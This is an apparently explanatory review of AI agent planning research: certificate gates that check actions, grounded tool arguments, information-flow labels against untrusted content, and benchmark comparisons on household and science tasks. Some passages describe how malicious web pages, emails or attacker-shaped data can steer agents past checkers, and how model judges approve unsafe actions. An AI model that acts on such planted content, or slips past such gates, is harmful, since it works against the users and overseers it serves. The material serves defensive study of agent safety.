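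A larger test replayed 7,488 recorded tasks, of which 4,805 called for an unsafe action. The gate stopped every unsafe action and allowed every harmless one. But Zhang and colleagues gave it certificates that were correct by assumption, so the result shows only that the gate applies its rules correctly. A smaller test with three other models has the same limitation.

The replay is more informative about what happens when a part is missing. Letting the model issue its own certificates allowed every unsafe action to go ahead, as if there were no gate. So did omitting predicates from the schemas or trust labels from the certificates. Each version still had a check before every action, but the check no longer required the evidence that would have exposed the problem.

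Using a model as the judge did little better. In a separate test with 200 tasks, GPT-5.4 still approved 91 percent of unsafe actions when given the list of required predicates and a warning about untrusted content. The best version of this judge approved 79 percent of unsafe actions and refused more than a quarter of harmless actions.

Two tests used certificates that the checkers produced from actual content. In the first, the gate stopped all 140 unsafe actions and the agent completed all 60 harmless tasks. In the second, which used a live browser, the gate stopped all 85 unsafe actions and allowed 30 of the 35 harmless ones. It referred the other five to the user because it couldn't verify the website. The gate therefore interfered little with harmless work in these tests, but both test sets were small and the researchers had constructed them. Even with no failures in 140 cases, the true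 failure rate could be as high as 2.7 percent.

These results depended on several checkers agreeing. When the gate used only one, it let through 40 percent of the unsafe actions that rested on a false belief about the page. When an attacker controlled the structure of the data that one of the checkers read, 428 of 600 attempts succeeded. The gate moves the risk from the model to the checkers, which still make errors, but these are easier to measure and fix.

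The schemas are another weak point. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to write them for 12 new tools, for which experts had listed 50 necessary predicates. It produced 46 percent of these under strict matching, and 88 percent when predicates with a similar meaning also counted. Testing the schemas against attacks and repairing them raised the second figure to 96 percent, and experts then added the rest in less than a minute per tool. AEC relies on a language model to list each plan's preconditions, so, judging by these figures, omissions could be common there. AEC's planner writes a new list for every plan, so an expert could not review it just once, as a bank's expert can with each tool's schema.

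### Models that never write the values

Sah and colleagues' proposal would catch an invented identifier after the model had written it, whereas *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) doesn't let the model write such values at all. For each value a tool needs, the model has to cite either a passage in the conversation or a field in an earlier successful response. A program then copies the value from that source and converts its format if necessary. The application can also set defaults. An agent that worked this way couldn't have entered "John Doe" unless the name had appeared in one of those places.

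The system also separates what the planner expects from what the agent has. It turns each tool into an action like those in STRIPS, with the required inputs as preconditions and the outputs as effects. Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. To get a forecast, the agent needs coordinates and a date. The planner can't know the coordinates in advance, so it tracks only whether a latitude is available. It plans one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts.

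This plan assumes the city lookup will return a latitude, but the program records a latitude as available only after a response has contained one. A failed call can remove facts from the record but cannot add any.

The rule prevents false facts but doesn't show what a failed call did. After a call times out, the program would still need to check the actual state before retrying, to avoid duplicates like the second welcome message.

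A citation can also be real but wrong. After the Paris lookup, the record shows that a latitude is available, but not which city it belongs to. The model is supposed to add a second coordinate lookup, for Nice, and a second date lookup, for Tuesday, which makes seven calls in total. If it cites the Paris coordinates for the Nice forecast instead, the program accepts them because they come from a successful response. Another language model should notice the error when it compares the completed call with the request, which is soon enough for a forecast but too late to stop a payment.

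Shrestha and colleagues tested the system with three models on four benchmarks. It outperformed an ordinary tool-using agent in all 15 comparisons, by between 5.1 and 28.9 percentage points, with the smallest gains for the strongest model. The citations explain only part of the improvement. With gpt-oss-20b, removing the citations lowered scores by 3.6 to 5.4 points, while having a language model do the planning lowered them by 4.4 to 16.8. The full system used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent. The researchers did not test whether citations protect against malicious content.

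### The parallel with information-flow control

Information-flow control, an older method from computer security, has a similar structure. As *Flowsh* (2026) summarizes it for agents, the method labels each input, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and checks them before each tool call. Its use to protect actions from unreliable data dates back to work by Biba in 1977, according to *PerMIT* (2026).

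The simplest version has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). If a program combines data with different labels, the result is untrusted:

T ⊔ U = U.

Processing information can't raise its level of trust. The system in *SPA* (2026) applies this rule to agents, so a summary of an untrusted email is still untrusted, however well the model writes it. Most parts of AEC have a counterpart in this system.

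| Information-flow control | AEC |
|---|---|
| Untrusted data | Beliefs in *ŵ* |
| Trusted data | Grounded facts in *w* |
| Processing can't make untrusted data trusted | Beliefs can't produce facts |
| Endorsement, such as a user confirming a value | A query |
| Check of the labels before an action | The verifier |

The method lets untrusted data contribute to an action without authorizing it. In FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, a rule for sending messages can require that the decision to send and the choice of recipient come from trusted data, while the text of the message may come from a web search. A malicious web page could then put nonsense in the message but couldn't change who receives it.

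Language models make this hard to apply. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor outside the model sees what the agent reads and what it does, but not how one leads to the other. To be safe, the monitor has to assume that everything the model has read influenced its next output. Once the agent reads one untrusted web page, all its later decisions are treated as untrusted, and it can't take any action that requires trust. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this spread of untrusted labels as a well-known problem.

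FIDES limits the spread by hiding untrusted results from the model that plans. That model receives only a name for each result, such as "email 1", which it can pass to another tool. If the plan depends on what the email says, a second model with no access to tools reads it and answers in a restricted format. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit of information from the email, so a policy may allow it. In tests with GPT-4o, with the rules enforced, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks on average than a simpler planner and stopped all the attacks in the benchmark.

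*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes an earlier system, CaMeL, which separates the two roles in a similar way. One model writes the plan as code from the user's request, and another extracts information from untrusted sources. CaMeL also records each value's source and checks it whenever the agent calls a tool.

But trusted data is not always grounded. FIDES labels a model's output according to what the model has read. If the model has read only a trusted owner's request, its guess that the apple is in the fridge counts as trusted too. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted. To enforce Qu's rule, a program would have to treat the model itself as an untrusted source, as Zhang and colleagues' gate does.

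This safeguard can also fail when an agent writes down a guess and later reads it back. Suppose an agent writes "the apple is in the fridge" in a shared shopping list and reads the list the next day. The text now comes from outside the model, so a program that checks only where it was read could record it as an observation. *Trident* (2026) would prevent this because, at the start of each new task, it treats anything the agent wrote during earlier tasks as untrusted.

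Neither the labels nor the verifier fully controls which action the agent proposes. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that an agent must read data to make decisions, so misleading data can affect its judgement even if the agent never mistakes it for an instruction. Some systems restrict this influence. *SPA*, for example, labels an action untrusted if an untrusted value determines whether it runs. AEC is more permissive because it lets beliefs decide which plans to drop. A false note in the kitchen saying all the apples are upstairs could therefore send the robot on the same needless walk as a bad prediction about the fridge, even if every fact the verifier used was correct.

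## What experiments show about the gains and the price

AEC's check should prevent failures, and its predictions should save queries. Qu's experiments give some evidence that the check works but barely measure how many queries the predictions save. A later study by Huang and colleagues measured both failures and resource use, but its agents either acted on their guesses or made none.

### AEC and WALL-E on household tasks

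On ALFWorld's usual test set of 134 tasks, AEC had an average success rate of 98.7 percent. The next-best method, WALL-E 2.0, had 98.3 percent.

*WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relies more on predictions than AEC does when deciding whether to act. Its agent uses a language model to predict whether the next action will succeed, and revises the action until the model predicts success or the agent runs out of attempts. The agent also compares its predictions with actual outcomes and learns rules that override later predictions, such as the rule that mining fails with the wrong tool. *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a record of where the agent has seen each object, but the agent can still act on a prediction of success.

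| Task type | Tasks | WALL-E 2.0 | AEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 24 | 100% | 100% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Clean and place | 31 | 100% | 100% |
| Heat and place | 23 | 96% | 97% |
| Cool and place | 21 | 100% | 95% |
| Move two objects | 17 | 94% | 100% |
| Average of the six types | | 98.3% | 98.7% |

The averages give every task type equal weight, although some types have more tasks than others in Shridhar and colleagues' test set. Counted by task, both agents completed about 132 of the 134. One task equals about 0.75 percentage points, so AEC's lead of 0.4 points is less than a single task. AEC's 97 percent on heating can't come from one run, because 22 of 23 tasks would be 96 percent and all 23 would be 100. The figure may be an average over several runs, but Qu doesn't report how many or how much they varied.

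AEC also depends on WALL-E for its world model. Qu used a version called "wall-E@5", presumably WALL-E after five rounds of learning. The original WALL-E averaged 95 percent, so the planner Qu built around it may have added almost 4 points. But WALL-E 2.0 gained nearly as much by learning more about the environment, without adding a check that ignores predictions.

ALFWorld lets agents recover from wrong guesses, so it may understate the benefit of a rule against unsupported commitments. When an action fails, the game reports that nothing happened, and the agent can try something else. If a wrong guess uses up only a step or two out of 50, an agent that guesses can score almost as well as one that checks.

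### Learning from failures

AEC completed 88 percent of tasks in its first round and about 98 percent after three or four rounds of refinement, with most of the gain in the first two. Between rounds, Qu's program used failed attempts to adjust the predictor or its uncertainty estimates, and to repair the verifier where an observation had contradicted one of its inferences.

AEC already separated beliefs from grounded facts in the first round, when it failed about 16 tasks. A planner can keep the two separate and still fail often if its predictions or inference rules are poor. Qu doesn't say whether AEC learned from its attempts at the 134 test tasks. If it did, its later scores partly measure performance on tasks it had already tried. Zhou and colleagues trained the original WALL-E on separate tasks.

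The success rate also doesn't distinguish between committing to a plan that can't work and never finding a plan that passes the check. Qu's theorem concerns only the first kind of failure, but the published results don't count it separately, so they can't show how often a certified plan was infeasible.

### Removing the verifier

Qu also tested AEC with one part removed at a time. One version has no verifier, so the planner commits to a plan from the list that the predictions have narrowed. The other version keeps the verifier but removes the thresholds the planner uses to choose between a query and a prediction.

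| Version | Failure rate | Replanning rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full AEC | 2 | 3 |
| No verifier | 9 | 6 |
| No thresholds for querying | 4 | 5 |

If the failure rates are percentages of the 134 tasks, the full system failed about 3 tasks and the version without a verifier failed about 12. Assuming one run of each, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 percent of the time. The version without thresholds failed about 5 tasks, which is too close to 3 to be good evidence that the thresholds reduce failures.

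These results support checking plans, but they don't show that the check has to ignore predictions. Removing the verifier also removed the compatibility check between the plan and the goal. That may explain part of the difference, because the compatibility check greatly improved Qu's earlier block-stacking planner. Qu doesn't report a test of the separation rule itself, which would keep the whole verifier but let it read *ŵ* as well as *w*.

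The replanning figures are also hard to interpret. Qu counts a failed task as having used the maximum number of rounds, so extra failures raise the average even if nothing changes in the other tasks. Qu doesn't give the maximum, but if it were 45, the extra failures would explain the whole rise from 3 to 6. The measure comes from Zhou and colleagues' tests in Minecraft, where the maximum must have been above 45 because one agent averaged 45.29 rounds on some tasks.

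Qu also does not explain how the version without thresholds chose between querying and predicting. If it had predicted everything, the published verifier would have rejected nearly every plan. This version completed about 96 percent of tasks, so it must have queried many facts, perhaps by looking up whatever the leading plan still needed.

The choice of language model mattered about as much as the verifier. AEC completed 98 percent of tasks with GPT-4 or Qwen3-14B and 97 percent with DeepSeek-R1-14B, but only 91 percent with Llama-3-8B. The language model writes the candidate plans, so the verifier can approve a good plan only if the model produces one.

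### Science experiments

Qu's second benchmark, ScienceWorld, is a text environment in which agents carry out simple science experiments. The main rival there is WKM. Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Planning with World Knowledge Model*, trained a model that gives the agent general advice before a task, such as where an egg is likely to be. During the task, the same model summarizes the current situation, and the program looks up similar situations from expert attempts. The agent then takes the action *a* with the highest value of

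γ P_agent(*a*) + (1 − γ) P_know(*a*),

where P_agent is the agent's own probability for the action, P_know is the share of those similar situations in which the expert took it next, and γ sets the balance between them. No separate step checks the predictions before the agent acts on them.

| Agent | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| WKM with Llama-3-8B | 60.12 | 54.75 |
| AEC with Llama-3-8B | 61.36 | 58.62 |
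| GPT-4, prompted to alternate reasoning and acting | 67.32 | 65.09 |

AEC leads WKM by 1.24 points on seen tasks and 3.87 on unseen ones. Qu interprets the larger lead as a sign that grounding helps when conditions change. That is plausible, because a learned predictor should make more mistakes in unfamiliar settings. However, Qu didn't test AEC on ScienceWorld without the verifier, so the lead could come from another part of AEC. The GPT-4 row, which comes from Qiao and colleagues' tests, suggests that a stronger language model can matter more than the choice between AEC and WKM.

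The three rows may not use the same measure. Qiao and colleagues report average reward, which gives credit for partly completed tasks, while Qu defines only a success rate. Elsewhere in the paper, Qu still describes the ScienceWorld evaluation as planned and promises details in a later version. Qu does not appear to have updated the paper since the first version of 3 February 2026.

### The missing costs

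The saving from pruning is still unmeasured because Qu gives no results for Query-Only, a baseline that makes no predictions and looks up every missing fact before it commits. Comparing it with AEC would show how many steps the predictions save and how many tasks they cause the planner to fail. Qu also gives no counts of queries or tokens for any agent. The abstract says AEC needs fewer replanning rounds than strong rivals, but the paper has figures only for AEC's own three versions.

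Zhou and colleagues did publish costs for the original WALL-E in Minecraft. They tried the world model and the learned rules separately and together.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Replanning rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No world model, no learned rules | 37% | 35.36 |
| World model without learned rules | 38% | 33.53 |
| Learned rules given directly to the agent | 61% | 23.13 |
| World model with learned rules | 69% | 15.77 |

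The world model was almost useless until rules learned from real outcomes corrected it. The corrected model reduced replanning by about a third compared with giving the rules directly to the agent. It also reduced average token use from about 72,400 to 60,300, even though each prediction used tokens. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern for WALL-E 2.0 in Mars, a similar game that changes some of the usual rules, such as what happens when a player eats a cow. An uncorrected world model raised the score from 4.0 to 4.1 percent, and a corrected one raised it to 15.3 percent.

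### Acting on observations or on assumptions

Huang and colleagues' study shows the drawbacks much more clearly. Their conservative agents rely only on known facts, while their aggressive agents fill the gaps with assumptions. The researchers tested each strategy with a "planner", a language model that writes the actions itself, and with a "formalizer", a language model that describes the problem in a formal planning language for standard planning software to solve.

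Each of the 100 problems in Coin Collector, the game about finding a coin, had nine rooms with hidden connections. The table gives the planners' averages per problem across Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. A failed attempt almost always ends when the game rejects a move.

| Planner | Problems solved | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 100% | 0.04 | 4.37 |
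| Aggressive, no statistics | 99% | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 100% | 1.53 | 2.53 |

With statistics about which rooms tended to be adjacent, the aggressive planners saved 1.84 model calls per problem, or 42 percent, but had 1.49 more failed attempts. That is worthwhile if avoiding a failed attempt matters less than saving about 1.2 calls. Without the statistics, they saved only 0.58 calls and had 2.76 more failures, so avoiding a failure would have to matter less than saving about a fifth of a call. In this game a rejected move leaves the agent where it was, so a failure does about as little harm as it can.

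The difference in calls grew with the distance to the coin. When the coin was two moves away, aggressive planners with statistics made 1.83 calls, compared with 3.14 for conservative ones. At five or six moves, the aggressive planners made 3.87 calls and the conservative ones 6.62, but the aggressive planners' failed attempts also rose, from 0.83 to 2.87.

The aggressive agents took a while to discover some of their wrong assumptions. In 20 percent of their planning rounds, a move succeeded but led to a different room than planned. Almost all of these rounds later ended in a rejected move, so the agent eventually found out that its map was wrong.

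Huang and colleagues also built a household version based on ALFWorld, with five rooms, 15 pieces of furniture or containers, and 15 movable objects. They gave the models no statistics, but arranged the contents realistically so that the models could use their general knowledge. Aggressive planners made about a third fewer calls than conservative ones with DeepSeek-Flash (3.81 against 5.69) and about 38% fewer with Qwen3.8-27B (3.67 against 5.89). However, the aggressive planners had more failed attempts, with 2.83 against 1.33 for DeepSeek-Flash and 2.67 against 0.14 for Qwen3.8-27B. Gemini-3-Flash attempted only ten of these problems, too few to say much about its efficiency.

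The formalizers were the exception. On the household problems, conservative formalizers had more failed attempts than aggressive ones (11.58 against 10.65 for DeepSeek-Flash, and 5.29 against 3.07 for Qwen3.8-27B) and made two to three times as many calls. Conservative agents plan in shorter stages, so they have to rewrite the formal description more often, and each rewrite may introduce another error. Avoiding assumptions therefore helps little if the agent can't reliably write down what it has observed.

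DeepSeek-Flash had a related problem in Coin Collector. Its conservative formalizer made almost no assumptions but still averaged 1.59 failed attempts. In 96 percent of those failures, its description placed the agent in the wrong room. The model had typically copied the starting position, which was correct when the model first received it, instead of updating it.

### Statistics that override observations

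Huang and colleagues conclude that the aggressive formalizers treated the statistics almost as facts. When a connection was highly probable according to the statistics, the models often wrote it into the formal description as though it were certain. This is partly because the format only allows a connection to be included or left out, so the models could not record that it exists 83 percent of the time. The prompt also included an instruction to infer whatever was missing.

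The Gemini-3-Flash results are better evidence of overreliance. The statistics reduced its formalizer's failures caused by wrong assumptions from 2.38 to 1.29 per problem, but failures that contradicted a known connection rose from 0.47 to 0.79. In some cases the model added a likely connection back after observing that it was absent. AEC's separate stores are designed to prevent this.

### Mixing the strategies

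Huang and colleagues tested two hybrid planners. The "free" hybrid lets the language model choose whether to assume missing facts or work towards a smaller goal. The "fixed" hybrid starts with assumptions and switches to observed facts after a set number of failures. With statistics, both solved every Coin Collector problem. The fixed hybrid averaged 1.05 failed attempts and 2.87 calls, which is about a third fewer failures than the aggressive planner but a third of a call more. The free hybrid behaved almost exactly like the aggressive planner, with 1.39 failures and 2.48 calls.

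Hybrid formalizers were less dependable. With DeepSeek-Flash, the fixed hybrid had more failed attempts than either pure strategy, mainly because the model incorrectly tracked which room the agent was in.

The researchers recommend conservative planning when an agent has no reliable background knowledge, since assumptions then save little and fail often. They prefer aggressive planning when the knowledge is reliable and mistakes are easy to undo, as on a familiar website. For costly or irreversible actions, such as steps in an automated laboratory, they think conservative planning is probably worth the extra model calls. They suggest a hybrid when it is important to limit both model calls and mistakes. They haven't tested this advice in real settings.

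### Using predictions only to explore

Huang and colleagues did not test the agent most relevant to AEC, one that uses statistics to decide where to look but plans only with connections it has observed. They count even this use of statistics as a form of commitment, so their conservative agents never received the statistics. The 42 percent saving therefore combines the benefit of having good information with the benefit of acting on it before checking.

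An exploring agent could probably keep part of the saving without the failures. In Coin Collector, it would use the statistics to pick, from the connections it had already seen, the one most likely to lead to the coin. In Huang and colleagues' tests of ordinary search programs, a program that always went to the nearest unvisited room it knew of took 7.15 actions on average, while one with the complete map took 4.09. Perfect predictions could therefore save the first program about three actions per problem.

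The effect of wrong statistics is also untested, because Huang and colleagues calculated theirs from the test problems themselves. Wrong statistics should make an exploring agent visit the wrong rooms first, but every move would still follow a connection it had seen. An aggressive agent would also attempt moves through connections that don't exist.

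## When acting on a prediction may be the better choice

Observations can be wrong or out of date, so even a grounded fact is only probably true. A decision theorist could object that Qu's two classes of information are therefore unnecessary. The planner could instead consider how likely each entry is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do, and act on a prediction whenever checking it isn't worth the effort.

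### Acting and looking in one calculation

The standard model for such decisions is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research to AI planning. A POMDP has sets of states, actions and possible observations. *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′, *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) is the probability of then observing *o*, and *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.

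The agent keeps a probability *b*(*s*) for every state. Kaelbling and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state, but unlike the beliefs in *ŵ*, it combines prior expectations with everything the agent has observed. After action *a* and observation *o*, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) / Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*).

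The value of a belief state is the best total reward the agent can expect from it,

*V*(*b*) = maxₐ [Σₛ *b*(*s*) *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σₒ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*) *V*(*b*ₐᵒ)],

where *b*ₐᵒ is the updated belief state and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The formula has no separate category for looking. Stopping to ask a question costs time, and driving forward can reveal a dead end, so every action both changes the world and provides information. A look has no reward of its own, but it raises the second term if it leads to better decisions later.

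In Kaelbling and colleagues' best-known example, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. It gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen first, which loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85 percent of the time. After one growl from the left, the agent is 85 percent sure that the tiger is there. Opening the right-hand door would then score 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so the agent should listen again. A second growl from the left raises the probability to 97 percent and the expected score to about 6.7. The best long-run policy is to listen until one side has produced two more growls than the other, then open the other door. If listening is only 65 percent accurate, the required difference is five growls.

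Qu's rule works badly in this game. A growl is an observation, so AEC's formula for queries would add "the tiger is on the left" to *w* after the first growl, and a plan to open the other door could pass the verifier. The rule depends on where a fact came from, not on how strong the evidence is, so it can be too lax as well as too strict.

Kaelbling and colleagues object that planners that mark facts only as known or unknown can't represent being fairly sure of something. This matters because an agent that is fairly sure of the combination to a lock may sensibly try it before looking it up.

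However, the probabilities computed with a POMDP are right only if *T*, *O* and the starting probabilities are right, and Kaelbling and colleagues assume a correct model. Their method also has to list every state, which is impractical for a kitchen with many containers.

### What a look is worth

For a single precondition, the calculation is short. Let *p* be the probability that the prediction is right, *L* the loss if the planner acts on it and it is wrong, and *c* the cost of looking. If a look always gives the right answer, the planner should look when

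(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the planner is 95 percent sure of a prediction and checking it costs 1. If a mistake would cost 10, acting on the prediction has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so checking isn't worth it. If a mistake would cost 1,000, the expected loss is 50 and the planner should check. The two options break even when a mistake would cost 20. Decision analysts call the expected loss that checking would avoid the value of information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes this value, for risk-neutral people, as the expected monetary benefit of learning the answer before choosing.

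In the apple task, the model gave a 90 percent chance that the microwave was open. If the door is closed, the robot may need only one extra step to open it, so the expected loss from acting on the prediction is a tenth of a step. Qu's rule still requires the robot to use a full step to check the door before it commits. AEC's thresholds don't help, because they depend on the model's confidence and don't account for how serious a mistake would be.

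Now suppose a plan has five preconditions, each with an independent 95 percent chance of holding. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 percent. If a failed plan causes a loss equal to 10 looks, the expected loss from acting without looking is 2.26 looks. Checking the preconditions one at a time, and stopping at the first bad result, takes 4.52 looks on average, so the planner should still act without looking. The break-even loss is 4.52 / 0.226 = 20 looks, the same as for one precondition, because the chance of failure and the average number of looks grow by the same factor.

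If all five facts concern things on the same counter, one look can check them all. That look uses 1 unit and avoids an expected loss of 2.26 units, so looking is the better choice. If the possible loss is 1,000 units, the expected loss is 226, and even five separate looks are clearly worthwhile.

### Facts nobody can check beforehand

Some preconditions concern the future. To heat the apple, the robot needs the electricity to stay on for the next two minutes, and no query can establish that when the robot commits. If the plan lists this as a precondition, the strict rule forbids the robot from ever heating the apple. The plan can pass only if the planner leaves the prediction out, even though the plan relies on it.

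The problem is more serious in medicine, where a doctor can't observe whether a drug will work for a patient before giving it. A planner could replace "the drug will work" with "the drug worked for 70 percent of similar patients in a trial", which is a fact it can look up. That keeps the prediction out of *w*, but the verifier would certify only that the evidence exists. The treatment would still fail for about three in ten patients.

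### Where the 95 percent comes from

A defender of the strict rule can reply that the formula relies on the model's estimate of its own chance of error, so an overconfident model makes the planner skip looks that it needs. Suppose predictions made with 95 percent confidence are right only 80 percent of the time. With a loss of 10, the true expected loss is 2, so the robot should look, but the planner calculates 0.5 and goes ahead.

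Researchers have to estimate observation error rates too, and these can be just as misleading. In one case, a query with a 2 percent error rate led to a wrong commitment 28 percent of the time. Researchers can also measure a model's calibration by checking a few hundred predictions it made with 95 percent confidence and counting the errors. The result should be a fair guide to the model's reliability in similar kitchens.

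How much testing a model needs before the planner can act on its predictions without checking them depends on the loss from a mistake. If a check has a loss of 1 and a mistake has a loss of 10, the planner can skip the check when the error rate is below 10 percent. About 30 correct predictions in a row would be reasonable evidence of that. If a mistake has a loss of 1,000, the error rate has to be below 0.1 percent, and showing that would take about 3,000 correct predictions in a row.

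When the stakes are high, a planner needs very precise knowledge of the model to justify skipping a check, but only rough knowledge of the camera to justify making one. Suppose a prediction has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, acting on a wrong prediction means a loss of 1,000, and checking with a camera means a loss of 1. If the camera catches nine out of ten wrong predictions, the check cuts the chance of error to 0.5 percent and the expected loss from errors by 45. Even if it caught only half of them, the check would cut that loss by 25. A false alarm would reduce this benefit if it made the planner abandon a good plan.

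### Why the highest-rated plan disappoints

A model can be right on average and still overrate the plan the planner chooses. Suppose there are three plans, each with an 80 percent chance of working. The model rates each plan at 70, 80 or 90 percent, with equal probability and independently of the others. The highest rating is 90 percent in 19 of the 27 possible combinations, 80 percent in 7 and 70 percent in 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest rating. That rating averages 86.7 percent, but the chosen plan still works only 80 percent of the time. With ten plans, the average top rating is 89.8 percent.

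A planner that overestimates a plan's chance of success may act when it should look first. Suppose failure means a loss of 8 and looking means a loss of 1. If the planner rates a plan 90 percent likely to succeed, it calculates an expected loss of 0.8 from acting, so it acts. But if the true chance of success is 80 percent, the expected loss is 1.6, and the planner should have looked.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the same thing happens whenever people choose the option with the highest estimated value and take the estimate at face value. The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ a lot, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to their simulations. A plan that is far better than the rest will usually get the highest rating without help from luck.

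The usual statistical remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar options, and to move noisier estimates further. This approach is called hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) identifies it in Smith and Winkler's paper and in a similar one published a year later. In the example, the ratings contain no information about which plan is better, so the estimates should move all the way back to 80 percent. The planner needs a record of how earlier plans turned out to know that the ratings are uninformative.

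Selection can also favour plans that look better than they are because an observation was misread. But a new observation of the chosen plan provides evidence that wasn't used to choose it, while running the model again may only repeat the error that ranked the plan first.

### Systems that act on their beliefs

Several recent systems let an agent act on a probability without first turning it into a fact. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, designed one for an agent's long-term memory. Suppose an online service times out a few times. An ordinary memory might store "the service has failed", after which the agent avoids the service and never finds out that it is working again. Liao and colleagues' memory also keeps rival explanations, such as a temporary limit on requests, each with its own score. New supporting evidence of strength Δ changes a score *p* to

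min(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ), 0.99),

so no conclusion ever becomes certain. Evidence for a rival conclusion lowers the score to 0.25.

On ALFWorld, the agent completed 59.9 percent of tasks with this memory and 28.7 percent when each entry held a single conclusion. The probabilities likely explain only part of that gap, since ReadAgent, an existing memory system that doesn't use them, reached 54.0 percent.

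The agent acts on the scores without a separate check. A language model assigns each piece of evidence a strength, and Liao and colleagues warn that the scores are not calibrated probabilities. The scoring formula also treats every piece of evidence as independent. If each of three timeouts supports "the service has failed" with a strength of 0.7, the score reaches 97 percent, even if one network fault caused all three.

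*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) tested GPT-4o on the tiger game. A program calculated the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and GPT-4o received these instead of the history of growls. This version succeeded in 38 of 40 games. Two other versions, one given only the latest observation and one that described its beliefs in words, each succeeded in 32. Both opened a door on their first turn in every game, relying on a single growl. The advantage of the Bayesian version is uncertain, because it succeeded in only 21 of 25 games in a further run and brought no clear gain in reward in a second, larger environment. The researchers also gave the program the game's true probabilities, which a household robot wouldn't have.

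*Robust Visual Planning under Partial Observability and Perceptual Uncertainty* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) describes a robot planner that uses the probabilities a vision model gives to "true" and "false" for each predicate. The model isn't expected to be calibrated about objects outside the picture, so it can also answer "null", which leaves the planner's existing probability unchanged. The planner collects the most likely states until their total probability reaches a threshold θ, then looks for a plan that works in all of them.

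Suppose the apple is on the counter and the microwave is open with 90 percent probability. With θ at 0.85, the planner considers only the case where the door is open, so it can choose plan B based on a belief. With θ at 0.95, it must also consider the case where the door is closed. It can then add a step that opens the microwave, provided that this does no harm if the door is already open. The new plan works whether or not the door was open, so even Qu's rule would not require checking it.

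Azran and colleagues' evidence consists of two worked examples. In one, a robot has to fetch a bowl it can't see. A vision model that writes the plan directly produces one that depends on the bowl being within reach, while their planner opens the cabinet first, which works whether or not the bowl is inside.

### Beliefs that only guide the search

Better information about unseen objects can help an agent even when it still has to find the object before using it. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents could ask where an object might be. One version of the agent had only a record of past observations, so when it asked about an unseen object, it learned only that the object had not been seen yet. The other version also had a list of places the object could still be, with a probability for each. This second version did consistently better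 on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld with two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B.

Kumar and colleagues changed ALFWorld so that objects were more likely to start in some places than others. Agents that saw only the list of possible places eventually completed about as many tasks as agents that also saw the probabilities, but they took longer.

These beliefs were unusually accurate because the researchers built them by hand from the games' rules about where objects can start. In one task, the egg was in the garbage can. An agent without the list used up its steps searching places where the game never puts eggs, while an agent with the list eventually reached the garbage can. The experiment therefore shows that accurate beliefs help, but not that a model can learn them.

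The location beliefs only guide the agent. If one is wrong, the agent goes to an empty drawer, and the game won't let it take an egg that isn't there. In the combined version on ALFWorld, however, WALL-E also predicts whether each action is valid before the agent takes it, so another kind of prediction helps decide which actions are allowed.

*Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to Qu's approach. Its robot planner marks each predicate as known to be true, known to be false or unknown, and plans actions to settle the unknown ones, such as looking into a cup from above to see whether it is empty. The planner doesn't use probabilities, and it assumes while planning that every observation is correct. If something unexpected happens, the robot updates its record and replans.

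### Strict checks where a mistake is permanent

The lock example suggests a compromise. Suppose trying the combination takes 1 unit of effort, looking it up takes 5, and the agent is 80 percent sure that it remembers the number. If it tries first and looks the number up only after a failure, it spends an average of 1 + 0.2 × (5 + 1) = 2.2 units. Looking it up first takes 6. If one wrong attempt jams the lock for good, a loss equal to 100 units, trying first uses or loses an average of 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21, so the agent should look the number up. The agent is equally confident in both cases, but when a failed attempt is harmless, trying the combination is also a way to check it.

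In principle, the expected-cost formula already covers permanent losses, because the planner can enter a large *L*. But *L* is hardest to estimate for disasters that have never happened, and an agent can't learn from a mistake that ends the task. A fixed requirement to check avoids relying on either estimate. Not every permanent change is serious, though. Cutting an apple is irreversible and hardly matters. A rule graded by reversibility should therefore consider the size of the loss as well:

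| Action | If the planner can check the fact | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Look only if (1 − *p*) × *L* > *c* | Try the action and observe the result |
| Permanent, small loss | Use the same formula, with a tested error rate | Act if the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss |
| Permanent, large loss | Check, however confident the model is | Reduce the possible loss, or leave the decision to a person |

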